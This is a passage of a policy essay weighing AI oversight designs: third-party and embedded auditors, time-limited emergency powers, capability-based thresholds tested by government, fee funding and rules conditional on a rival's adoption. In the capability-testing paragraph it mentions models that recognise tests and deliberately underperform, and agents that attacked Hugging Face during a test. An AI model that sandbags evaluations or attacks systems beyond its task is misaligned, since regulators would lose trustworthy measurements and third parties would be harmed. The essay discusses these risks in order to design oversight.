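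Under the White House accord, AI developers choose their own auditors. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a better arrangement. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid the auditors from a central fund and had others check their work. Those auditors reported pollution more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. But measuring smoke is much easier than deciding whether a model is safe, and an honest auditor with poor tests could still give the public false confidence.

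Embedded evaluators work inside the company, so they can see a model before its release and watch how staff use it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at nuclear plants since the late 1970s. For AI, the main difficulties are that experts are scarce and someone might leak a company's secrets. The usual objection is that inspectors who spend every day with a company start to think like its employees. They can also miss problems, as dozens of government examiners inside JPMorgan Chase did in 2012, when its traders in London lost about $6 billion. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit embedded evaluators, but only voluntarily, so either company could ask them to leave.

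### Acting sooner once a risk is known

If Congress gave an agency powers in advance, the agency could act on a new risk without waiting for a law. The export controls used in June and November are a precedent for this, but the June order also left Anthropic's customers worldwide without access to two models.

Officials may also use a broad power for something legislators never intended. Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The government later used one section of it to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. A federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that Congress had not authorised this. Congress had given the section an expiry date but renewed it several times. For AI, Congress could limit each emergency order to a few weeks unless a court extends it. A short order would still give officials time to find out whether a model is dangerous.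 The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic is a good reason not to let the executive branch decide alone.

A threshold tied to tested capability could keep a rule current without a new vote. American bank regulation already does something similar. Each year the Federal Reserve designs a new hypothetical economic crisis, and the capital a large bank must hold depends partly on how much it would lose in that crisis. For AI, a developer's duties could depend on whether its model can complete a particular kind of cyberattack, regardless of how much computing power was used to train it. The government may be better placed than companies to run some of these tests. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* points out that no private company can match the government's access to classified intelligence and its expertise in defending against biological and nuclear weapons.

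But running a capability test is harder than counting computing operations, and officials can only do it once there is a model to test. A company could also train its model to do badly on the test, or the model might recognise the test and deliberately underperform. Keeping the test secret would help, though banks sued the Federal Reserve in 2024 partly because they could not see how it calculated their losses. Testing can also be dangerous, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to be taking a test.

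Agencies can pay for all of this with fees, as the FDA did for faster drug reviews after 1992. If frontier developers had combined annual revenue of $100 billion, a 0.1 percent fee would raise $100 million a year, ten times CAISI's budget.

An agency funded by company fees may start to treat the companies as its customers. The FDA negotiates its performance goals, including review deadlines, with the industry. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. FDA officials disputed the data. Still, an AI regulator should probably receive its fees whether or not it approves models quickly, and Congress should set the amount so that companies can't bargain over it each year.

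### Making a rule depend on a rival

A government that fears falling behind can adopt a rule that takes effect only when its rival adopts the same one. Such a rule helps in the middle case of the two-country game, where each country would be strict if it trusted the other. When *C* is 50, for example, a country with this rule gets 4 if its rival is strict and avoids the −3 it would get for being strict alone.

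The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, used a version of this idea. It could take effect only after it was joined by at least 11 countries that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's use of the restricted chemicals. That took less than 16 months. The treaty also restricted trade with non-members, which gave them a reason to join. But chemical factories are easier to monitor than AI training, and manufacturers were developing substitutes for the chemicals. A similar AI agreement would need inspections, which would cost money and could reveal secrets.

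The strongest objection to a conditional rule is that it lets a rival country decide when a country's own people are protected. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change had a similar condition and took more than seven years to enter into force, because the United States refused to join and the other countries had to wait for Russia. An American safety rule that depended on China could take even longer to enter into force. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that Trump said in September that he did not want to work with President Xi on governing AI. A condition therefore makes most sense for rules that would seriously slow a country's developers. Incident reports take developers so little time that Congress could require them without waiting for Beijing.
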